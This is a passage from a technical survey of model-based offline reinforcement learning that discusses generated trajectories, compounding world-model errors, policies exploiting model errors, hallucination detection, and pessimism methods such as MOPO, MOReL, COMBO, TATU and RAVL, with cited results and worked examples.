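A generator can also produce more trajectories than training requires, so that the worst can be discarded. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such a filter on Cheetah-dir, a simulated running task. Filtering cut the error in the generated dynamics from 0.0089 to 0.0031 and raised the policy's score by 54.7. It also kept some new states, and the number of physically valid generated states rose from 99% to 109% of the number of real states.

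Filters can select for good behaviour as well as accuracy. *FaST* (2026) describes two ways to do this using the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the usual behaviour in that state. The first generates five times as many transitions as needed and keeps the 20% with the highest advantage. The second draws several candidate actions for each generated state, keeps the best, and only then generates the outcome, which leaves the mix of states unchanged. Both methods remove actions such as accelerating towards a queue, although the critic needs data on the outcomes of those actions.

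*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally how much harm unselected data can do. Its method, CEDGE, uses plenty of data from a standard simulator and a little from a target version with different gravity or friction. CEDGE trains a diffusion model on the larger dataset and guides it with an "energy", a score that is low for trajectories that fit the target dynamics and earn a high return. An additional term counteracts the influence of the policy that collected the data. The sampler subtracts the gradient of this energy, much as ordinary guidance adds the gradient of a log-probability.

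CEDGE then keeps the trajectories that best fit the target dynamics and, from those, selects the ones with the highest predicted return. A trajectory that fits those dynamics poorly is therefore discarded even if its predicted return is high.

On 16 variants of two tasks, a policy trained only on the small target dataset averaged 46.0. Adding trajectories from an unguided diffusion model lowered the score on every variant and reduced the average to 18.5. Adding CEDGE's trajectories instead raised the average to 51.7 and improved the score on 15 of the 16 variants. Across a wider set of 32 variants, CEDGE averaged 47.0, compared with 44.6 for MOBODY, which uses step-by-step rollouts. CEDGE's advantage over step-by-step rollouts is therefore modest, and much smaller than its advantage over unguided diffusion.

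### OASIS: generating safe data

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) applies conditional generation to safety. Many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which works badly if that behaviour was unsafe. Yao and colleagues call a dataset "tempting" if it comes from behaviour that earns more reward than the best safe policy could, usually by breaking the constraint. A "conservative" dataset comes from behaviour that stays well within the constraint but earns little reward. Giving more weight to the good trajectories helps if there are enough of them, but a tempting dataset contains very few.

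OASIS generates the missing ones in four stages:

1. **Train the generator.** A diffusion model learns to generate short sequences of states, conditioned on their total cost and total reward. Training hides the condition 25% of the time to allow classifier-free guidance.
2. **Generate.** The sampler starts from a recorded state and requests a cost below the limit together with a high reward. Yao and colleagues used three different cost settings to keep the data varied.
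3. **Label.** The generated sequence contains only states. One network infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and two others predict the reward and the cost of each step.
4. **Train the policy.** An existing algorithm, BCQ-Lag, learns from the generated transitions. It keeps the policy close to its data and subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight that rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

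The tests used a simulated ball, car and drone, each with two tasks. The robot earns reward for moving fast in one direction in the Run tasks and for following a circle in the Circle tasks. It incurs a cost for crossing a boundary and, in the Run tasks, for speeding. The table shows reward and cost after training on tempting datasets, averaged over three runs. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit. FISOR is an earlier safe offline method.

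| Task (reward / cost) | BCQ-Lag on recorded data | FISOR | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.44 / 2.52 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

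OASIS was the only one of nine methods to stay within the cost limit on all six tasks. It also earned the highest reward of any safe method on every task except CarRun, where three other safe methods earned more. The comparison with BCQ-Lag is the most informative, because OASIS uses the same learning algorithm and changes only the data. On CarCircle, changing the data cut the cost by almost three quarters and barely affected the reward. On DroneRun, it made the policy safe, but the policy hardly did the task.

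On CarCircle and DroneRun, the average cost is within the limit, but costs vary so much between the three runs that at least one run on each task must have exceeded it. The limit is also generous, at 20 per episode. Yao and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step outside the boundary in the Circle tasks, so a reported cost of 0.89 (89% of the limit) means about 18 steps out of bounds in an episode of up to 300. The cost on BallRun also varied with the number of denoising steps, from 0.16 with 10 steps to 0.79 with 20 and 0.00 with 40, although the reward stayed steady and Yao and colleagues describe OASIS as robust to this setting.

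They also derive an upper bound on how far the policy can exceed the limit. The bound is the sum of the errors in the generator, the inferred actions and the policy's imitation of the data, multiplied by 2C/(1 − γ), where C is the highest cost of a single step. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so errors that sum to 0.1 would allow the policy to exceed the limit of 20 by another 20. The bound assumes that some condition exists for which the generated states closely match those of the best safe policy.

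OASIS makes a policy safer by training it on more safe behaviour rather than by simulating danger. The policy therefore sees few violations and gets little practice at recovering from one. If a gust pushed the drone across the boundary, the policy would be in a region that the generator had been set to avoid. The same generator could produce dangerous segments, since requesting a higher cost yields segments with a higher cost. But it learned to generate high-cost segments from datasets full of violations, and records of human driving contain very few crashes.

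## Why do imagined trajectories reach states that could not occur?

An imagined car can drive through a queue of traffic, or stop in a shorter distance than its real brakes allow. Such states have two separate causes. First, the model takes its own predictions as inputs, so small errors can compound from step to step, even if the actions come from a fixed list. Second, a policy that maximises reward inside the model will favour actions whose value the model overestimates, including some whose predicted outcomes are impossible.

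### How small errors grow

Suppose that a single prediction is never off by more than e, whatever the state and action. Suppose also that when the same action starts from two slightly different states, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most L in one step. After one step, the imagined state is within e of the true one. The second prediction starts from this slightly wrong state, so the old error can grow to Le, and the model can add a new error of e. If E_H is the error after H steps, then

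$$E_H \le e + L\,E_{H-1} \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If L were 1, the errors would add up without being amplified, and the bound would be 0.5 after 50 steps. If L were 0.9, old errors would shrink with each step and the bound would never exceed 0.1.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound for environments with random outcomes. In this version, L can be the growth factor of the real system or of the model, whichever is smaller. The bound is exact when the dynamics are deterministic and linear, but otherwise the error may be much smaller. In CGSE's latent model, for example, the error grew only about ninefold between the first frame and the fiftieth.

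How fast errors grow depends mostly on the system being modeled. A hanging pendulum damps small disturbances, while one balanced upright amplifies them. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) compared the effects of the system, the data collection and the model's training, using simulated and real data, and found that the system's dynamics had the strongest influence on the shape and size of the error.

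The bound is less reassuring offline because it requires an e that holds for every state and action, and the error can only be measured near recorded ones. A rollout can drift into regions where single predictions are much worse. The proof also assumes that the actions are fixed in advance, but a policy chooses each action based on the imagined state, so an error in the state can change the next action too.

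Small model errors can matter a great deal near an accident. The car from the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so if it starts braking 23 metres from the queue, it will hit the queue at about 20 km/h. If the model slightly overestimates the braking, at 9 metres per second every second instead of 8, each step adds an error of only 0.1 metres per second to the speed, but after about 22 steps the imagined car has stopped with nearly 0.8 metres to spare. A car can stand that close to a queue, but this one could not have stopped there, so the model has predicted a safe state that is infeasible.

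### How a policy selects the model's errors

In that example, the error happened to favour the car. Training a policy to maximise reward pushes it towards such errors, much as the maximum in the critic's target selects overestimates.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. If a policy picks the action with the highest estimate, that action's predicted value therefore averages 1.54, while its actual value is 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) reported this figure and called the effect the "optimizer's curse". *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their results, which give 0.56 for two options and 0.85 for three.

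Rollouts offer far more than ten options, since ten actions at each of five steps give 100,000 possible sequences. If their errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 4.4. But sequences that share steps also share errors, and Smith and Winkler note that positive correlation reduces the disappointment. Clear differences between the options also reduce it, from 0.85 to 0.22 for three options whose true values are 1 apart. Selection does the most harm when the errors are large compared with the real differences between actions, as they may well be for actions missing from the record.

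van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that the effect does not depend on where the errors come from. They found large overestimates in a standard algorithm, DQN, on some Atari games, and on two games its scores dropped when the overestimates began. Their method uses one network to choose an action and another to estimate its value, so an error that makes an action look attractive need not also inflate its value. This is less help against a world model's errors, because two critics trained on the same imagined crash-free future would both inherit the mistake.

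Shorter rollouts slow the growth of errors, but selection can exploit even a single wrong prediction. Selection also adds to the distribution shift. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

Because the critic bootstraps from impossible states, they also distort the values of real ones. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call this the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. They compared four versions of Dyna, combining forward or backward simulation with one-step or multi-step updates. Only the backward, multi-step version avoids updating real states towards imagined ones, and the results supported the hypothesis. ROMI's backward rollouts, which end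 in recorded states, are based on a similar idea.

### An agent that cheated in its own dream

The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's initial Doom experiments. The controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. Players cannot extinguish fireballs in the real game, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes in its retelling.

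The controller was a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters, and an evolutionary search selected the versions that survived longest. Even this simple policy could exploit the model, and the search needed no gradients from it. The controller's inputs also included the model's internal state, which was an unusual advantage. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and argue that it let the controller look for ways to manipulate that memory directly.

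The vanishing fireballs are a different failure from the one at the lowest randomness setting, where the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. Running random actions in the model would have exposed that failure, but could easily miss the vanishing fireballs, which depended on particular movements that the search found by optimising against the model.

Researchers call the second failure *model exploitation*, in which a policy scores well in the model by relying on the model's errors. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase became established after Ha and Schmidhuber's work and the MBPO paper by Janner and colleagues, although researchers had already discussed "model bias" and compounding error for years.

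### Can a more accurate model prevent exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines a model as exploitable if some policy earns more reward than another in the model but less in reality. A model with small prediction errors can still be exploitable, because exploitability depends on whether the model ranks policies correctly.

The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if policies can vary continuously, for example by braking with any probability between 0 and 1. The only exceptions are models in which policies rank exactly as they do in reality and models in which all policies have the same return. For any policy, there is a direction of change that raises the return fastest in the model and a direction that raises it fastest in reality. Unless these directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises the imagined return while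 lowering the real one. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

Many such reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore asks when a model can avoid any reversal larger than ε in both the imagined and the real return. For rewards between 0 and 1, this holds as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1 + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

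Here δ is the model's largest one-step error in its transition probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, or γ of about 0.91. The more common γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps and requires an error of about 0.0001 or less.

These are worst-case results for environments with finitely many states and actions. They show that a harmful pair of policies may exist, but not that training will find it. δ is also as hard to measure offline as the model error in MBPO's bound.

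### Three kinds of hallucination

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) defines a *hallucination* as a visually plausible prediction that departs from the real dynamics. It argues that hallucinations come mainly from poor data coverage rather than from the model's design.

MMBench2, a dataset built to investigate this question, contains 65,600 trajectories from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. Its 427 hours of video come with the true actions and rewards, and the behaviour ranges from expert policies and human play to random actions. A model with 350 million parameters was trained on 200 of the tasks, and the other 10 were kept for testing. The model largely follows the design of Dreamer 4. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from earlier codes and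 actions, and a decoder turns codes back into images.

Each stage can fail in its own way. In a *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the current scene before the model predicts anything. For instance, given an unfamiliar maze, they may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but substitute the walls of a training maze, so every later prediction starts from the wrong layout.

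In an *action-ignoring* hallucination, the model predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by swapping actions between sequences. If the prediction error rises by less than about 10%, they count the actions as ignored. A driving model with this fault could show the same road ahead whether the car brakes or accelerates.

A *scene-diverging* hallucination is an impossible event during a longer rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if it matches the true video no better than repeating the last frame would. This is a crude test for danger. A fireball covers few pixels, so a rollout could pass even if the fireball wrongly vanished.

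### Predicting where the model will fail

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels and no extra training:

1. Decode the predicted code into an image, then encode that image again. A large change suggests that the code does not correspond to a scene the model can represent.
2. Watch the prediction form. Like a diffusion model, the dynamics model refines each frame in several steps, and an estimate that keeps shifting in the later steps is a bad sign.
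3. Repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure how much the results differ.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, the rank correlation between each signal and rollout quality was about −0.80, so higher signals usually went with worse predictions.

They also tested how well the signals separate hallucinations from accurate predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ignored actions, the signals scored 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the amount of motion alone. For divergent scenes, they scored 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.93 for motion alone. The signals therefore improve on motion alone in detecting ignored actions but add very little in detecting divergence.

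The test sequences came from recorded behaviour, not from a policy trained to maximise reward in the model. Such a policy could choose actions that lead to errors the signals miss. For example, a model that confidently predicted no fireballs from every noise sample would score low on the third signal, so that signal would not flag the error.

### Filling the gaps in the data

The first remedy changes how the existing data is sampled. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang sampled every task equally and trained the encoder, decoder and dynamics model for another 30,000 steps each. This improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on average, or about 18% less squared pixel error. The model also became more sensitive to actions. Extra training does not explain the greater sensitivity, which almost disappeared when the dynamics model was trained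 for the same number of extra steps with ordinary sampling.

Equal sampling cannot supply situations that nobody recorded, so Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories for each of the 10 unseen tasks. Their "curiosity" method generates several candidate trajectories in the world model, uses the first warning signal to find the one most likely to contain hallucinations, and carries it out in the real environment. They compared this with other ways of collecting the same number of trajectories. The table gives the rollout quality relative to repeating the last frame, and the task score on a scale from 0 to 1, where a random policy scores 0.118.

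| New data for the unseen tasks | Rollout quality (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Hansen and Wang emphasise that the agent reached about 90% of the expert score with curiosity data, which required no expert. Curiosity data brought 57% of the improvement that expert data did over the model that received no new data. The 57% figure is itself uncertain because each score averages only three episodes per task. On 10 familiar tasks, the agent scored 0.308 with the combined data and 0.384 with human play alone, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly noise. The agent also plans inside the model as it acts, so its scores do not measure how well a policy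 trained on imagined trajectories would perform.

Adding data from random actions improved the model's predictions, raising rollout quality by about 15 decibels, but led to a lower task score than adding no data. Hansen and Wang suggest that their task scores mainly measure accuracy in the narrow range of situations that matter for reaching the goal, which random actions may not cover.

The results support the claim that coverage matters, but they do not rule out other causes. Hansen and Wang did not vary model size, and the number of frames recorded for a task barely predicted its hallucinations, scoring 0.53 to 0.60 on the same scale as the warning signals. This does not refute the claim, because frame counts are a poor measure of which situations the frames show. But Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced some of MBPO's failures to how it trained its model, and more data alone might not have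 fixed those.

Part of the perceptual problem can be solved without new interaction. Wan 2.1 VAE, an existing model trained on much larger datasets, reconstructed the unseen tasks at 36.6 decibels, compared with 17.3 for Hansen and Wang's own encoder and decoder before they saw any data from those tasks. This helps the world model represent an unfamiliar scene, but does not teach it what happens when the car accelerates there.

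Curiosity-driven learning requires real interaction, which strictly offline learning excludes by definition. It would also be dangerous in many of the settings where people want a world model. If the model knows little about collisions, a method that seeks out its likely failures may choose to drive toward one. Seeking errors can also be wasteful. In *PROWL* (2026), a policy rewarded for the world model's prediction errors learned to swing the camera around rapidly unless a strong penalty kept it close to a reference policy. Hansen and Wang could collect risky trajectories without harming anyone because all their tasks were simulated. They leave open whether their findings extend to larger models or to noisy data from real robots.

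## How is a policy kept from exploiting the model's errors?

Offline methods can't collect new experience to correct the value of an action that looks good only because of a model error. Most of them therefore rely on *pessimism*, which means treating uncertain outcomes as worse than the model predicts. MOPO lowers the imagined reward, MOReL sends the rollout to a bad state, COMBO lowers the critic's value estimates, and TATU stops the rollout early.

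### MOPO puts a price on uncertainty

Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization) in 2020. It generates short branched rollouts much as MBPO does, but replaces each imagined reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about what follows from action a in state s, and λ controls how much that uncertainty lowers the reward. Suppose braking has a predicted reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.02, while accelerating, which no driver in the data did, has a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.8. With λ = 1, the penalized rewards are 0.48 for braking and 0.2 for accelerating. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.49 and 0.6, so accelerating looks better again.

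If the penalty is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return. To see why, suppose rewards lie between 0 and r_max, so that no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). Let d(s, a) be the gap between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking one step in the model instead of in reality can then inflate the expected value of the next state by at most d(s, a) × r_max/(1 − γ). Replacing the real steps with model steps one at a time, and adding up these amounts, gives

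$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) \le \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t d(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where η̂ is the policy's return in the model, η is its return in reality, and the average runs over imagined trajectories. Now suppose that u is never smaller than d and that λ equals the fraction in front of the average. Rearranging gives

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

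MOPO maximises the return on the right-hand side. A policy with a high penalised return must do at least that well in reality, because the penalty for each model error is at least as large as the return that the error could add.

In practice, neither assumption holds. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ would have to be 99, and an error of just 0.01 would cancel almost the whole reward for a step. Designers therefore tune λ to a much smaller value. Computing d requires knowing the real dynamics, so MOPO estimates u from its ensemble. *Uncertainty-Driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes this estimate as the largest spread that any network predicts for the next state. It can be small where all the networks make the same mistake, and large where the environment is noisy but the data are plentiful.

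### MOReL sends unknown actions to a halt state

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. It measures the largest distance between any two networks' average predictions, and a pair counts as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold. The policy then trains in an altered model:

$$P_p(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

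$$r_p(s,a) = \begin{cases} -\kappa & \text{if } s = \text{HALT} \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

HALT is an *absorbing* state, meaning no action leads out of it, and every step there gives a reward of −κ. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return from entering it is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If that is lower than any return possible in the real environment, sending unknown state-action pairs to HALT can only make a policy look worse than it is. The remaining overestimate comes from errors in the known region, where the threshold is meant to keep them small.

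MOPO's penalty rises gradually with the model's uncertainty, so a policy can still cross a short uncertain region if enough reward lies beyond it. MOReL prevents this by sending the policy to a terminal state, HALT, whenever uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A threshold set slightly too low can cut off a useful manoeuvre. MOReL also treats harmless unfamiliar situations the same as those that end in a crash, so the policy gets no practice with dangers missing from the data.

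### COMBO lowers the values themselves

MOPO and MOReL both depend on an uncertainty estimate, and neither offers much protection where that estimate misses an error. COMBO, a 2021 method by Yu and colleagues, does without one. It trains the critic to minimise

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

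The first term pushes values down on imagined state-action pairs and up on recorded ones, with strength β. The second is the usual term, which pulls the estimate towards the target y on a mixture of real and imagined data.

The effect is easiest to see if the critic stores a separate value for every pair. Let ρ be the share of imagined data that a pair makes up, d its share of the recorded data, and m its share of the mixture. Setting the derivative to zero gives

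$$Q(s,a) = y - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{m(s,a)}$$

In the earlier car example, the critic valued braking at 5 and wrongly valued accelerating at 9. Suppose braking in this state makes up 10% of the recorded data and 2% of the imagined data, while accelerating makes up none of the recorded data and 10% of the imagined data. If the mixture is half recorded and half imagined, the value of braking rises by 1.33β and the value of accelerating falls by 2β. Accelerating still has the higher value when β = 1 (7 against 6.3), but braking does when β = 2 (7.7 against 5).

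Under this formula, any state-action pair that appears only in the imagined data loses 2β, however accurately the model predicts its outcome. This protects the policy from errors on which the whole ensemble agrees, but it also penalizes correct predictions about unrecorded actions.

### TATU cuts the rollout short

TATU (Trajectory Truncation with Uncertainty), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, limits which imagined data reach the policy at all. It adds up the model's uncertainty along the rollout and stops when the total passes a limit ε:

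$$U_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} u(s_i,a_i) > \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\max_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{data}} u(s,a)$$

The limit is the highest uncertainty of any recorded pair divided by α, so it adapts to the dataset and becomes stricter as α grows. If the highest recorded uncertainty is 1.0 and α = 2, the limit is 0.5. A rollout whose steps each have an uncertainty of 0.1 then keeps five steps, while a rollout that enters an unfamiliar region, with 0.3 per step, keeps only one. TATU works on top of another method, such as MOPO or COMBO, and can subtract a further penalty where it cuts the rollout.

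Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a policy's return under these rules and its true return. The bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), while MOReL's grows with 1/(1 − γ)². But the highest possible return is the largest reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so a bound of that size rules out very little, and the experiments are more informative.

On 12 D4RL datasets of simulated running and hopping, TATU raised COMBO's average score from 66.8 to 72.0, with gains on eight of them. It raised MOPO's average from 49.4 to 71.3, but Zhang and colleagues used an unusually weak MOPO baseline. They give MOPO a score of 32.7 on one Hopper dataset. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists 103.5 for MOPO on that dataset and an average of 70.3 across the same 12. Most of the apparent gain over MOPO may therefore come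 from differences in how well each group tuned it.

TATU's tests on that Hopper dataset also show that too much caution lowers the score. TATU combined with MOPO scored 26.7 when rollouts were limited to one step, and between 100 and 105 when the limit was three to ten steps. Raising α from 2 to 5 lowered the score from 104.4 to 52.8 and made it vary widely between training runs.

Adding up one-step uncertainties can also miss errors that depend on earlier events. *Reliability-Guaranteed and Reward-Seeking Sequence Modeling for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that pushes a chair into a passage. A model that no longer has this information may later predict that the robot passes through the chair. The paper's method, RT, generates trajectories with a Transformer that takes the whole history as input, and stops once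 an accumulated error score passes a threshold. RT outperformed TATU on four tasks, but its longer memory may not be the reason, because RT also works backwards from recorded states and seeks out high rewards.

### The penalty on real legged robots

Most tests of these methods use simulated robots and low-noise data. Li, Krause and Hutter applied MOPO's penalty to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They first released the work as *Offline Robotic World Model* (2025) and retitled it *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* for the 2026 ICLR conference.

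The world model predicts the robot's motion and ground contacts from the last 32 measurements, taken 50 times a second. An ensemble of five networks makes each prediction, and the disagreement between them serves as the uncertainty estimate u. In tests, it correlated strongly with the model's actual error and grew along the rollout as errors accumulated. The policy learned to walk at a commanded speed in 4,096 parallel environments simulated by the world model, with rollouts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds.

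The result depended heavily on the penalty λ. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the world model but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. At 2.0 or above, the policy kept to situations the model predicted well, and the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1.0 gave stable walking. The physical robots showed the same pattern when λ was 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0.

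This makes λ hard to choose offline. Imagined reward is a poor guide, since the policies that exploited the model scored well on it. High disagreement can indicate that λ is too low, but finding the best value still seems to require a test in a trusted simulator or on the robot, and testing on the robot is risky if it could injure someone.

The hardware experiments on ANYmal also varied the share of real data in a dataset of one million transitions:

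| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

The best mixture clearly improved on the policy that collected the data, which scored 0.79. A policy trained by ordinary online learning in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88, which is within the margin of error of the best result. Li, Krause and Hutter attribute the decline in the last two rows to real trajectories that contain too few examples of failure and other risky behaviour. These two rows are hard to interpret because the appendix lists about an hour of real data in total, or 200,000 transitions, which is inconsistent with mixtures containing two or three times as many.

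The experiment is strong evidence that a penalty on disagreement can keep a policy from exploiting a model on real hardware. It doesn't show that recorded real experience is enough, because at least 80% of the data in the two best mixtures came from a simulator. The simulator also supplied contact signals that the real recordings lacked and the model needed for accurate rewards.

### Why penalised methods can fail with a perfect model

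*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a penalty-based method can fail even when the model has no errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues took MOBILE, then one of the best such methods, and replaced its learned dynamics with the true ones, leaving everything else unchanged. Its score fell by more than 80% on five of nine D4RL datasets. On one Hopper dataset, it dropped from 112.6 to 6.1.

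The result also applies to other methods that penalize uncertainty. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so their penalties all become zero and the methods become identical. The penalties must therefore have been preventing some other failure. This argument does not extend to COMBO, whose correction does not depend on uncertainty. Sims and colleagues expect COMBO to fail too, but the MOBILE runs cannot show that.

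"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" traces the failure to the short rollouts. An *edge-of-reach* state is one that some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. It appears in the training data only as a next state, never as the start of an imagined transition, so the critic uses its value in targets but never updates it.

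A corridor of numbered positions shows the consequences. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1 or move right for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and this is the best the agent can do from any position. The dataset contains only position 0, the model is perfect, and rollouts last two steps:

1. A rollout can go from 0 to 1 to 2. It then ends, so the agent never tries an action at position 2.
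2. Suppose the untrained critic happens to value position 2 at 20, when the true value is 10.
3. The target for moving right from position 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which beats staying.
4. The target for moving right from position 0 is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which also beats staying.

The policy therefore moves right and gives up the reward of 1 per step. Generating another million rollouts would not correct the 20. A neural network can make the error worse, because raising the estimate at position 1 may also raise it at the similar position 2, which then raises the next target.

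The five-step branches in the car example have the same fault. They end before the car hits the queue, so even a perfect model generates no crash for the critic to learn from.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simple two-dimensional environment with 30-step episodes and 10-step rollouts. The standard procedure failed even with a perfect model, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. Training succeeded when they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states sampled.

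On a D4RL walking task, the critic's value estimates grew exponentially. Model exploitation could explain this only if imagined rewards had reached about 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true rewards. On ANYmal, imagined rewards were high while real performance was poor, which points to errors in the model. A designer can therefore check for inflated imagined rewards as a sign of model error. If the rewards are ordinary but the value estimates explode, that suggests a fault in the critic instead.

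### RAVL: pessimism about values

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, drops the penalty on the model and trains several critics. Each critic i learns towards the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

At well-trained states the critics' estimates are largely similar, so taking the minimum changes little. At edge-of-reach states training hasn't brought the estimates together, and the lowest is unlikely to be too high. In the corridor, if the critics valued position 2 at 20, 13 and 6, the lowest value would give a target of 5.4 for moving right from position 1, so the agent would stay. An extra term in training keeps the critics from becoming too similar.

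The table gives each method's score with learned and true dynamics, averaged over three datasets per robot from the results of Sims and colleagues.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned | MOBILE, true | RAVL, learned | RAVL, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

RAVL works about equally well with either model. With learned dynamics, it performs slightly worse than MOBILE on Hopper and Walker2d, but its total running time is about 70% shorter. Sims and colleagues also found that the penalties in older methods tend to be high where RAVL's critics disagree. This would explain why those methods work. States far from the data are usually both uncertain and at the edge of reach, so penalizing uncertainty also reduces the edge-of-reach problem.

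That conclusion may be specific to the benchmark. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models of the D4RL tasks are very accurate, which leaves the edge-of-reach problem as the main source of failure. They suggest combining RAVL with a penalty on uncertain dynamics for other tasks, where model errors and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together. RAVL alone would not detect that an imagined car brakes too well, because all its critics would be trained on the same error.

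### Can long rollouts replace pessimism?

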